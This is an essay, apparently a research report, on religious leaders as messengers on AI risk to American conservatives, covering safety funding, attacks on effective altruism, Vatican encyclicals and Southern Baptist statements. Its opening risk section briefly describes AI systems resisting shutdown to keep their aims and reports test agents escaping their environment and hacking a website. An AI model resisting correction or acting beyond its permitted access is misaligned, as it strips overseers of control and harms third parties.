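# Religious leaders as messengers on advanced AI to American conservatives

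## Why look to religious leaders to speak about AI risk?

Religious leaders have spoken publicly about artificial intelligence since at least 2019. Popes, Catholic bishops, evangelical pastors and denominational bodies have issued statements about it, on subjects from work and war to children's use of chatbots. Some people who fear the most powerful forms of AI hope that a pope or a pastor can reach American conservatives who distrust the secular donors and researchers behind most of the warnings so far. They see religious leaders as messengers, meaning people or bodies whose identity affects how an audience receives a message.

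### The risk, and who pays for work on it

Advanced AI here means systems at or near the frontier of general ability, including systems that may come to exceed humans. Some of the feared catastrophes involve a human culprit, such as a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a pathogen, but others could happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train modern AI systems on vast amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and they cannot simply inspect a system to learn its aims. If training gives a sufficiently capable system aims slightly different from the intended ones, it may resist correction, because it cannot achieve its aims if people switch it off. Researchers call this outcome loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive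 tasks.

People disagree about whether trained systems will have stable aims of this kind, but the idea is less far-fetched than it was. The philosopher Peter Singer recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's website (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*). The incident showed agents acting outside the limits their developers had set, though it was far from a catastrophe.

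Much of the money for work on these dangers comes from donors close to effective altruism, a largely secular movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which was launched by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion the organization has given to all causes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause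 area* shows that the fund put about 86% of its 2025 money into AI.

These sums are small by the standards of big philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave roughly 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI, of which the $168 million would be 22–37%. So one couple's foundation is the largest donor but not the only one, though the $168 million leaves out any grants it made under other headings, such as AI policy.

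### The complaint against the funders

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, gave the conservative complaint its best-known name when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud.

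In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion already spent by effective-altruist megadonors and people around the AI company Anthropic, and over $611 million in political gifts, 99.8% of them to Democrats. These are an opponent's figures, and the larger one covers political and charitable giving of many kinds, so it is not a measure of spending on AI safety. Effective altruism does lean left, though. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) notes that 70% of members placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey by the movement's own online forum.

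To a religious audience, the moral charge against effective altruism probably matters more than the money. *What Is Effective Altruism*, from the conservative newsletter The Dossier, calls the movement a "secular cult" that ranks "family, God, country and truth itself" below utility. It also dwells on Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement, and on his view that newborns don't have the same claim to life as self-aware persons. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which first appeared in the magazine Compact, opens with a gentler form of the same objection, that a parent rightly cares more for a daughter's smile than for a stranger's and that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect.

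The Trump administration took up the attack on effective altruism in September 2026. On September 8 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post warning that AI could kill everyone, which drew some 170 million views. Right-wing accounts on X then asked who had funded the alarm and repeatedly pointed to effective altruism, according to DataRepublican in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*. Within days the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A political adviser to Trump then wrote a memo, which circulated inside the White House, accusing the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" (text obtained by Curi and Caputo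 (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI*).

The funders do not deny their role. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that organisations such as Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July hack, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argues that charity should pay for unpopular work before governments are ready to regulate, and that events have proved his colleagues' early predictions right. He concedes that the effective-altruist label has "a lot of baggage". In 2025 his organisation told Roytburg that it backs "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum see unprecedented risks in AI. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism adds that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism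 wants to tell its own story* (2026)).

One claim in this quarrel is that donors manufactured the public's fear, but the evidence for it is thin. Sacks pointed out that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The worry has also continued despite the attacks. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

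The other claim is that the people warning about AI do not share conservative values. This one is mostly true, and although it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, it greatly affects who will listen to the warnings.

Choosing a conservative spokesperson does not guarantee that conservatives will trust a message about AI risk. In March 2026 Humans First, a campaign for limits on AI, brought together Trump supporters and a veteran of the left-wing climate movement in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the January 6 rally. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the campaign had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, the Dossier's publisher, accused the campaign of changing "the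 wrapper on a product". Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had not given to the Center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived, and that she had taken none of his money. Her critics were judging the message by its backers, and a religious leader with similar backers could face the same criticism.

The right is also divided over AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon joined left-wing Democrats in 2025 to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

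### Why identity can count for more than expertise

Few people have the time or training to judge claims about superintelligence for themselves, so they look at who is making them. Political scientists call this information a source cue, and using it as a shortcut is often sensible. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied Californians who had just voted on five rival car insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry wanted, voted much as well-informed people did.

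Who endorses a policy can also influence people more than what the policy says. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a stringent welfare programme and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals backed the stringent programme when they believed that Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed the generous one when they believed that Republicans did. Both groups denied that the party label had swayed them.

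Credentials alone do not make people trust an expert, because people use their loyalties to decide who counts as one. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman presented Americans with fictional scientists who had impressive academic records, and varied the position each scientist took on a disputed risk such as climate change. Participants were far more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy expert when his position matched the outlook of their own social group.

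Kahan's explanation is identity-protective reasoning, in which people reject a claim, or the person who makes it, when accepting it would put them at odds with their own group. A churchgoer who repeats a warning from a Bay Area charity may have to justify himself to his friends, but repeating the same warning from his pastor would not hurt his standing with them. He also has better reason to believe that his pastor isn't using AI to advance a hidden agenda. This makes religious leaders appealing messengers to people in AI safety, a field with many credentialed experts but few conservatives.

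The effect of source cues has limits. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) found that when people get a reasonable amount of information about a policy, its content moves them at least as much as their party's position does. Most people have little information about AI risk, so cues should matter more than usual. But the president provides a cue too, and he has called the danger a hoax, so a pastor who warns of losing control of AI is competing with a politician many in his congregation voted for.

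### The religious make-up of the two parties

The Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study classed about 23% of American adults as evangelical Protestants and about 19% as Catholics. Roughly seven in ten of the evangelicals and about half of the Catholics identified with or leaned towards the Republican Party, compared with a little under half of all adults. Somewhat more than a third of Republicans and Republican leaners are therefore evangelical, and about a fifth are Catholic. Pew sorts Protestants mainly by denomination. Surveys that count only white Protestants who call themselves evangelical or born-again give a lower evangelical share, around three in ten Republicans.

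Either way, these two traditions make up about half of the Republican Party or more. No secular institution concerned with AI has a comparable connection to Republican voters.

Other religious groups lean Democratic, Black Protestants heavily, Jews by about two to one, and Hispanic Catholics and Muslims by smaller margins. People with no religion also lean Democratic and are the party's largest bloc. An evangelical leader therefore speaks mostly to Republicans. A pope has followers in both parties, which is one reason the Vatican's recent texts on AI attract so much attention from people who want a movement that supporters of both parties accept.

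### Four conditions for a messenger to work

Belonging to the right church is only part of what has to go right. For a religious leader's words to shift conservative opinion on advanced AI, four things must happen:

- The audience hears the message. A Vatican document or a denominational resolution may never reach a Sunday sermon.
- The audience trusts the speaker on this subject. People can trust a pastor on marriage and still think him out of his depth on computing.
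- The audience takes the message to be about advanced AI, and not only about some other harm such as pornography, unemployment or chatbots that befriend children.
- The audience changes a view or an action because of it. Nodding along does not count, and neither does agreement from people who already agreed.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 conservative churchgoers have a bishop or pastor who warns about AI. Of these, 400 hear the message, 200 of those trust the speaker on the subject, 100 of those understand the warning to be about loss of control, and 20 of those change their view. Only 2% of the churchgoers are persuaded, even though no single step loses more than four-fifths of the people who reach it. Doubling the success rate at any one step would double the number persuaded, to 40 people.

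Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spokesman for a secular AI safety group addresses the same 1,000 people. The same 400 hear him, but only 40 trust him. He talks only about loss of control, so 36 of the 40 understand him correctly. If one in five of those is persuaded, as before, he changes about 7 minds, compared with the pastor's 20. The pastor persuades more people because more listeners trust him, even though a smaller share of those who trust him understand him correctly. If fewer than 36 of the 200 who trusted him had understood him to mean loss of control, he would have persuaded fewer people than the spokesman.

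In practice, the steps affect one another. A pastor may keep his listeners' trust by talking about children and jobs, but then they are less likely to hear about superintelligence. Some of the 200 who heard him without trusting him may become more opposed to the idea, and if 10 do, the net gain falls from 20 to 10. Some of the 20 might have changed their minds that month anyway, after reading about a hack in the news, so measuring the sermon's effect requires a comparison with similar churchgoers who never heard it.

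## What has the Catholic Church said about advanced AI?

A Catholic priest who wants to preach about AI can draw on Vatican teaching published since 2020. This teaching began under Pope Francis, who died in April 2025, and continued under Leo XIV, who devoted his first encyclical to AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document. Most of the teaching concerns AI in general, including its effects on workers, prisoners, soldiers and schoolchildren, with advanced AI as one part of that larger subject.

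### Francis: a pledge, a message and a speech

The first text, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, was not papal teaching. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that John Paul II founded to study bioethics, launched it in February 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president, signed it alongside a senior IBM executive, the head of the UN's food agency, an Italian government minister and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Pope Francis was ill that day, so Paglia read his speech for him.

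The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. For example, people should be able to get an explanation of how a system reached a decision about them, and they should know when they are dealing with a machine. The Call also recommended new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. Its promoters coined the word "algorethics" for the project, meaning ethics built into algorithms from the design stage.

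The Rome Call is a voluntary pledge without inspectors or penalties, so a company can sign it without changing what it does. Its value lay in the groups it brought together. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, and leaders of Eastern religions signed at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024.

Francis went further in his annual message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, which he devoted to AI. He argued that research and innovation are never "neutral", because the people who do them work within a culture and pursue particular ends. He listed judgments that institutions were starting to hand over to software, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or political asylum, and how likely a convicted person is to offend again. In all of these cases, a system trained on past decisions can repeat past injustices, and the person affected may not be able to find out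 the reason for the decision.

The message is best known for Francis's call for governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" to regulate the development and use of AI in its many forms. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. He also insisted on meaningful human oversight of weapons, because he believed that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a program.

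The closest thing to what Francis asked for came nine months later, when the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature. The United States signed it under President Biden. It deals mainly with governments' use of AI and leaves out national defence, one of Francis's main concerns.

In June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. He called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool" and built the speech on a distinction between choosing and deciding. He said a machine can choose among options using set criteria or statistical inference, while a person can also decide, which requires wisdom about what the options mean and responsibility for the result.

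Francis gave the example of a judge deciding whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. A program estimates the risk of reoffending from data such as the offence, the prisoner's behaviour in jail, his education and his credit rating. The judge formally makes the decision, but he may feel unable to go against the estimate. Francis feared that people would in this way lose the ability to decide about their own lives, without anyone having chosen this.

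He was firmest about weapons. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told the leaders, and he asked them to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He otherwise left the choice of measures to them, saying it was the job of politics to create the conditions for a good use of AI.

Francis's speech to heads of government carries little formal authority within the Church. It reached an audience that no encyclical would, but that audience was made up of politicians rather than churchgoers.

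### *Antiqua et Nova*

The most systematic of the Francis-era texts, the note *Antiqua et Nova*, appeared in January 2025, three months before Francis died. The Vatican departments, or dicasteries, for doctrine and for culture and education published it jointly, with Francis's approval, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal. An article also titled *Antiqua et Nova*, by the ethicist Alexander Filipović, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had said about AI over several years. Notes from the doctrinal department usually correct errors or condemn practices that conflict with the faith, but *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one does neither.

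The dicasteries addressed the note chiefly to the people who hand on the faith, naming parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They clearly did not expect most Catholics to read its 117 paragraphs, so parents, teachers and clergy would have to pass the message on.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) begins its argument with the definition of AI, citing John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who organised the 1956 workshop that launched the field. McCarthy wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. This definition is functional, since only the output matters. The Turing test is also functional, because a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's.

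The dicasteries accept that machines can be intelligent in this sense, and that they already surpass people at some specialised tasks. They object to the assumption that human intelligence is the same kind of thing. Their account of human intelligence comes largely from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways a single mind works. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step towards a judgment. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which must come first because reasoning needs a starting point.

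The dicasteries then describe features of human intelligence that a test of outputs would miss. Human thought is bodily, and people learn from hunger, touch, illness and growing up, as well as with and from one another. They also want the truth for its own sake, a desire that for believers ultimately leads to God. The examples include a craftsman who sees a shape in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right word to say. AI, by contrast, works by calculation on data, including records of human experience. The dicasteries conclude that it can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think".

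The Church's statements on AI rest on the *imago Dei*, the belief that human beings alone are made in the image of God. If intelligence is part of that image, then treating people as collections of useful functions demeans them, and performing the same functions does not make a machine their equal.

The dicasteries' account of what machines are may seem beside the point to a reader worried about advanced AI, since a program that plans a cyberattack without *intellectus* is still dangerous. The account is compatible with the work of AI safety researchers, who mostly ask what machines will do. But a pastor who took from the note only that AI cannot really think might wrongly conclude that there was little to fear from it.

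Some of the limits of AI that the note describes are firmer than others. The dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for future systems to imitate it better. Whether AI has a body is partly a matter of engineering, since developers also put AI into robots. The deeper claim, that no computation amounts to understanding, is philosophical, so better benchmark scores would not refute it.

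The most important consequence for policy is that if a machine does not understand or intend anything, it cannot answer morally for a decision, so a human being always must. Applying this to particular fields, the dicasteries say that doctors should not give up their judgment to a diagnostic system, employers should not use AI to watch and deskill their workers, and nobody should present a chatbot to a child as a person. They worry that a few companies control the main applications of AI, and they repeat Francis's call to ban autonomous weapons. A short passage early in the note mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as things that some researchers hope for and others fear.

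News coverage concentrated on the note's demands for oversight and regulation, as Commonweal observes, although much of the note is about what a human being is. The regulatory advice is fairly loose. The Vatican wanted responses "at all levels of society, following the principle of subsidiarity". Subsidiarity is the Catholic rule that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well, so a national government should leave to states, towns and families whatever they can manage themselves.

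American conservatives may find this the easiest part of the note to accept, because they already think along similar lines about federal and state power. Subsidiarity also bears on preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own rules on AI, but it doesn't settle the question, because Catholics can disagree about which level of government can do the job. A Catholic could argue from subsidiarity that states should stay free to protect their own children and workers. A Catholic could also argue that one state is too small to handle a technology that crosses borders, in which case the same principle would favour federal law, or even the treaty Francis wanted.

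### Leo XIV and *Rerum Novarum*

Pope Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, chose his name partly because of AI. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he chose it mainly in honour of Leo XIII, who addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI that challenged human dignity, justice and labour.

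Leo XIII responded with *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical of May 15, 1891 that began modern Catholic social teaching. He wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". He rejected socialism and defended private property, but set limits on what owners could do with it. He held that employers owed workers a wage that could support them, even if a desperate man would accept less, and that workers had a right to form associations. He also said the state had a duty to protect those who could not protect themselves, but that boards and associations should settle details such as working hours where possible, to avoid unnecessary state interference.

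That combination does not fit neatly into either American party. Its support for property and family and its suspicion of the state can appeal to conservatives, but it also supports unions and a just wage, as the left does. Such teaching also reaches the law slowly. The American priest John Ryan worked out the wage argument in his 1906 book *A Living Wage*, and in 1919 the US bishops asked for a legal minimum wage and for insurance against sickness, unemployment and old age. Congress did not pass a national minimum wage until 1938, 47 years after the encyclical, and the Depression and the unions did far more than the bishops to bring it about.

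Later popes marked anniversaries of *Rerum Novarum* with their own documents, and Leo XIV did the same. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates the signing to May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary. The Vatican published the text ten days later, at a launch where Anthropic was present. The title means "magnificent humanity", and the subtitle is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

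### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo contrasts two ways of building. One is the Tower of Babel in Genesis, where people who all speak one language set out to make a name for themselves by building a city with a tower that reaches heaven. God confuses their language, and they abandon the work. The other is a city that people build together. The contrast is about who does the building and for whose benefit. It is not an argument against technology, since both projects involve bricks, skill and ambition.

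Leo next argues that technology is "never neutral", an idea he shares with Francis. He had already put it to AI developers in November 2025, when he wrote to a forum in Rome that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". Designers who tune a video app to keep people watching, for example, have decided what their users' time is for, even if they didn't think of it that way. When a system selects what a billion people see, its designers make most of the important choices before anyone uses it. The common reply that a tool is only as good or bad as its user is therefore less convincing for such a system than for a hammer, where it works fairly well.

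Leo discusses concentrated power because, if designers make moral choices, it matters how many of them there are and who can hold them to account. In 1891 a mill owner controlled the wages and hours of the families in one town. A handful of AI companies may influence how people in many countries work, learn and get their news, and those people have no vote in the companies and often no practical alternative.

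The link with 1891 is closest on the subject of work. Catholic teaching values work as part of a person's dignity, not only for the income. John Paul II put this most clearly in his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, writing that work exists for the human being, and not the human being for work. On this view, a generous payment to people whom AI had put out of work would not fully make up for the loss. An economist might agree that jobs matter for reasons other than pay, but would probably want to know how much it costs to preserve each one. Leo's starting point rules out deciding on that basis alone.

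He also discusses truth and war. The earlier note warned of a "crisis of truth", because AI can produce text and images that people cannot distinguish from human work. In 2023 a fake picture of Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled people around the world, and in a message the next year he said that he too had been the subject of a deepfake.

The theologian Anna Rowlands considers the encyclical a significant development in Catholic thinking on war, according to a story featured on the US bishops' conference (USCCB) page *Magnifica Humanitas*. In discussing war, Leo turns to the just war tradition, the Catholic thought on when and how a state may fight. Two of its old rules are that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and that the harm must be in proportion to the aim. Applying either rule takes judgment, which Francis and the dicasteries had already said no machine possesses.

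Leo's most quoted demand is that the world "disarm" AI. He tends to use this word broadly, to cover more than obvious targets such as autonomous weapons. Within days of his election he asked journalists to disarm words, meaning they should rid public speech of prejudice and aggression. The encyclical also deals with unequal wealth and weakened human relationships, so a headline about disarming AI could wrongly suggest that it is only about weapons.

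The Church's policy recommendations on AI rest on its view of human dignity. It argues that people have a worth that does not depend on what they can produce, and that technology embodies its makers' choices, which can serve or damage that worth. A few makers now have so much power that their good intentions are not enough protection. Public authorities should therefore regulate AI, keep human beings responsible for grave decisions, and protect workers and the truth.

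A free-market Catholic could accept the early steps and reject the last, on the grounds that regulation often entrenches big companies because they can afford the lawyers and small competitors cannot. That objection is about the effects of laws, and the theology does not address it. A secular reader could support the regulation without believing that human beings are made in the image of God, which makes the document useful to people who want a coalition wider than the Church.

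A commentary that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that the encyclical differs from the 2025 document mainly in scope and authority. In this account, the dicasteries had laid the ethical groundwork, and Leo then gave the subject the full weight of papal social teaching rather than simply appending AI to older doctrine. The two texts overlap a good deal in content, so the encyclical's higher authority may matter more to a Catholic than any single new idea.

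### How the American bishops took it up

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) had taken positions on AI before the encyclical. In 2025 its committee chairmen sent Congress a letter that set out principles for AI policy, drawn from the same social teaching. In it, they describe AI as affecting many areas the bishops already had an interest in, such as work, family and education. The bishops have also addressed AI in one of their annual Labor Day statements on the economy.

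Letters like these give legislators principles but no bill to vote for. One advantage is that a Republican and a Democrat can both accept that AI should serve the human person, but they can also both say they agree with the bishops and then vote in opposite ways.

When the encyclical appeared, Archbishop Paul Coakley of Oklahoma City, president of the USCCB, welcomed it in a public statement. The conference also compiled a page of materials to help Catholics understand it. In June 2026 the Jesuits, Francis's religious order, sent Congress their own letter on AI.

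In September 2026 the bishops set up an AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, California. His diocese covers Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, so many of his parishioners work for AI companies. This should make the task force better informed, but conservatives elsewhere could see a San Francisco Bay Area bishop as too close to the industry or to California's politics.

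The bishops' next investment guidelines, due in November 2026, could affect companies more directly than any letter. The bishops' conference has published such guidelines for decades, most recently in 2021. They govern the conference's own money, and many dioceses and other Catholic institutions use them too. Investors who follow them refuse to hold certain shares, vote the shares they do hold, and put money into businesses that do good.

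Refusing to invest is probably the weakest of these options for AI, because another buyer will take the shares at nearly the same price. Shareholder votes might achieve more, since a religious investor can put a question about weapons contracts or children's chatbots on the ballot and force the board to reply in public. But such a proposal has almost no chance of passing at companies whose founders hold most of the votes. Some leading AI developers have also long been private companies, so a diocese cannot buy their shares on the stock market.

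### What binds Catholics and what does not

Catholics owe different responses to different statements by popes and bishops. Canon law, the Church's legal code, asks for the full assent of faith only to what the Church teaches as divinely revealed, such as the resurrection. None of the Church's AI texts presents anything new as divinely revealed. Catholics owe a pope's ordinary teaching on faith or morals what the code calls religious submission of intellect and will, which is less than the assent of faith but more than polite attention. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops in the 1960s, added that the weight of a papal teaching depends on the kind of document, how often the pope repeats the point, and how he words it.

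By this standard, *Magnifica Humanitas* ranks highest. *Antiqua et Nova* comes next, because a doctrinal note that the pope has expressly approved shares in his ordinary teaching authority. The peace message is also papal teaching but carries less weight, and the G7 speech carries less still.

The American documents carry less authority than many Catholics probably assume. In 1998 John Paul II ruled that a bishops' conference can issue binding doctrine only if its members approve it unanimously, or if two-thirds approve it and Rome then confirms it, and that no smaller body within a conference can teach with this kind of authority. The letter to Congress came from committee chairmen, so it binds no Catholic by itself, and neither will anything from the task force. A bishop can still teach with authority in his own diocese, and any papal teaching the letter repeats keeps the authority it already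 had.

A document's rank does not by itself determine how binding each statement in it is, because a single document usually mixes moral principles with advice on how to apply them. The US bishops wrote in their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons that universal moral principles bind Catholics, but that applying them to particular cases involves prudential judgments, on which people of good will can differ. Francis made a similar point in his 2015 environmental encyclical, saying that the Church does not presume to settle scientific questions or to replace politics.

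Autonomous weapons illustrate the difference between a moral principle and a judgment about means. The Church has taught for a very long time that a human being must answer for the taking of a life, and a Catholic who denied this would be rejecting a moral principle. The call for a treaty banning such weapons is a judgment about how to apply that principle. A Catholic officer could accept the principle and still oppose the treaty, arguing that inspectors could not verify compliance and that hostile states would cheat. But he would have to show that his alternative kept a person responsible, and pointing out that rivals were doing the same would not be enough.

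The same division applies to the rest. Catholics must hold that workers have a dignity that employers may not trade away, but they may disagree about whether to tax automation, subsidise retraining or leave the matter to employers. They must hold that lying is wrong even when a machine does it, but they may disagree about labelling AI-generated pictures. Predictions are a separate matter, because a pope has no special knowledge of when a capability will arrive or how many jobs it will replace. A Catholic can doubt his forecast without disloyalty.

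The boundary is less clear in practice, because people tend to classify the teachings they dislike as prudential. In 1961 John XXIII published *Mater et Magistra*, an encyclical for the seventieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, whose title calls the Church "mother and teacher". William F. Buckley's *National Review*, the leading conservative magazine of the day, thought it too favorable to the welfare state and replied with the quip "Mater sí, Magistra no."

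## What have evangelicals, Southern Baptists and other faith bodies said?

A group of American evangelicals published a statement on AI in April 2019, ten months before the Vatican's academy launched the Rome Call. Evangelical leaders have since issued resolutions, advice for churches and an open letter to President Trump. None of these has the standing of an encyclical, because evangelicals have no office like the pope's.

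### Authority without a pope

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with about 12 million members. Its churches choose their own pastors and run their own affairs, and the convention's constitution disclaims any authority over them. Each year the churches send delegates, called "messengers", to a national meeting that elects officers, approves a budget and votes on resolutions. A resolution on AI therefore records the views of the delegates at one meeting and does not bind pastors or churches.

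The wording of the resolutions reflects this. *Proposed Resolutions*, which contains the drafts for the June 2026 meeting in Orlando, opens the operative part of every text in the name of "the messengers" at that meeting. It then urges, encourages or calls upon churches to act, but never orders them to.

A committee does most of the writing of Southern Baptist resolutions. Wingfield (2026) explains in *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics* that its members have wide latitude to consider drafts that delegates submit beforehand and to write their own. Delegates can then try to amend or delete each text before they vote. They can also propose new resolutions from the floor, though few of those get far.

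The convention's one real sanction is to expel a church. In 2023 delegates upheld the removal of Saddleback Church in California, one of the biggest in the denomination, for having women as pastors. They could do so because the convention's statement of faith limits that office to men. That statement doesn't mention AI, so a church could have a chatbot write its sermons without breaching it.

Other evangelicals are even more loosely organised, and many attend churches that belong to no denomination. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) brings together about 40 denominations, but the Southern Baptists have never joined, and its president cannot instruct anyone in a member church. An open letter carries only its signers' personal standing. Evangelical leaders therefore depend on persuasion, while a pope can also appeal to obedience, though the difference is smaller in practice because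 many Catholics set aside papal teaching they dislike.

### The 2019 principles and the 2023 resolution

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) represents the Southern Baptist Convention on moral and political questions. Its president in 2019 was Russell Moore. More than a decade earlier, as a professor of ethics, he had asked his students to consider whether a church might baptise a robot. Christianity Today (2019) quoted him as saying that no issues kept him awake at night like those around technology and AI, and that the church had to be "proactive".

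More than 70 evangelical leaders signed *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* reported that its 12 articles cover subjects including privacy, sexuality, public policy and the future of AI. In each article the signatories affirm something and then deny something, a form evangelicals know from the 1978 Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy.

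The signatories accepted that AI could save lives in war, but wanted a human to oversee or review any lethal action. They warned against using AI to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to afford them. They also held that the public should help shape the rules for AI instead of leaving them to developers, and that nobody should ever delegate governing authority to a machine.

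The final article, on the future, has held up better than most predictions from 2019, when the best language models could barely keep to one subject for a page. The signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but said no machine would ever equal the worth of a person, who bears the image of God. They told Christians not to be afraid, but did not ask whether a machine of lesser worth might still be dangerous.

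Some readers complained that the principles were theologically too narrow. The ERLC replied that this was deliberate, because it was "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals", and that it wanted to add one perspective to a wider conversation.

Four years later, in June 2023, delegates to the convention itself adopted a resolution called "On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" in New Orleans, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI* (McWhorter, 2023) reports that an ERLC spokesperson said this made the Southern Baptists the first national denomination with a definitive statement on the ethics of AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* more cautiously describes it as "believed to be the first".

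The delegates declared that God alone can create life, but accepted that new technologies offer "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". They called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use these technologies with "the utmost care and discernment". They also asked people who use AI tools to do so honestly, and never to deceive others for gain.

The word "regulate" makes this a statement on public policy, but a very general one. The delegates named no bill, no agency and no kind of system that should be prohibited. A senator could quote the resolution to support strict licensing of AI developers or to argue that existing law is careful enough.

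The resolution was probably most useful to the ERLC's own staff. Brent Leatherwood, who had succeeded Moore as president, said it would be the cornerstone of the commission's advocacy on AI. A lobbyist for a denomination without bishops needs evidence that he is not just giving his own opinion, and a vote by thousands of delegates is the best evidence available.

### Advice for churches

Since 2023, most of the Southern Baptist texts have been about how churches should use AI. These should be considered separately from statements on public policy, although both rest on the same belief about the image of God. Ministers and members can follow advice on church life without any change in the law, but policy statements have no effect unless presidents, legislators or companies act on them. A pastor can refuse to let a chatbot write his sermons without having a view on whether Congress should regulate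 the company that made it.

*The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, is mostly the first kind. It begins with a theological framework and then works through cases. In one case, several church planters, who start new congregations and often hold a second job, discuss sermons. One uses AI to outline a Bible passage and gather resources. Another knows a pastor who lightly edits sermons that AI has drafted, and sees no problem with this because the pastor still does the preaching.

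The researchers disagree with him. They describe preparing a sermon as part of how God changes the preacher, so a pastor who skips the study loses something even if the sermon is sound. They call replacing this work with AI unwise and unethical, but accept AI as one tool among many, ideally used after the pastor has studied the passage himself. They also warn that AI systems make mistakes and may favour interpretations that Baptists reject.

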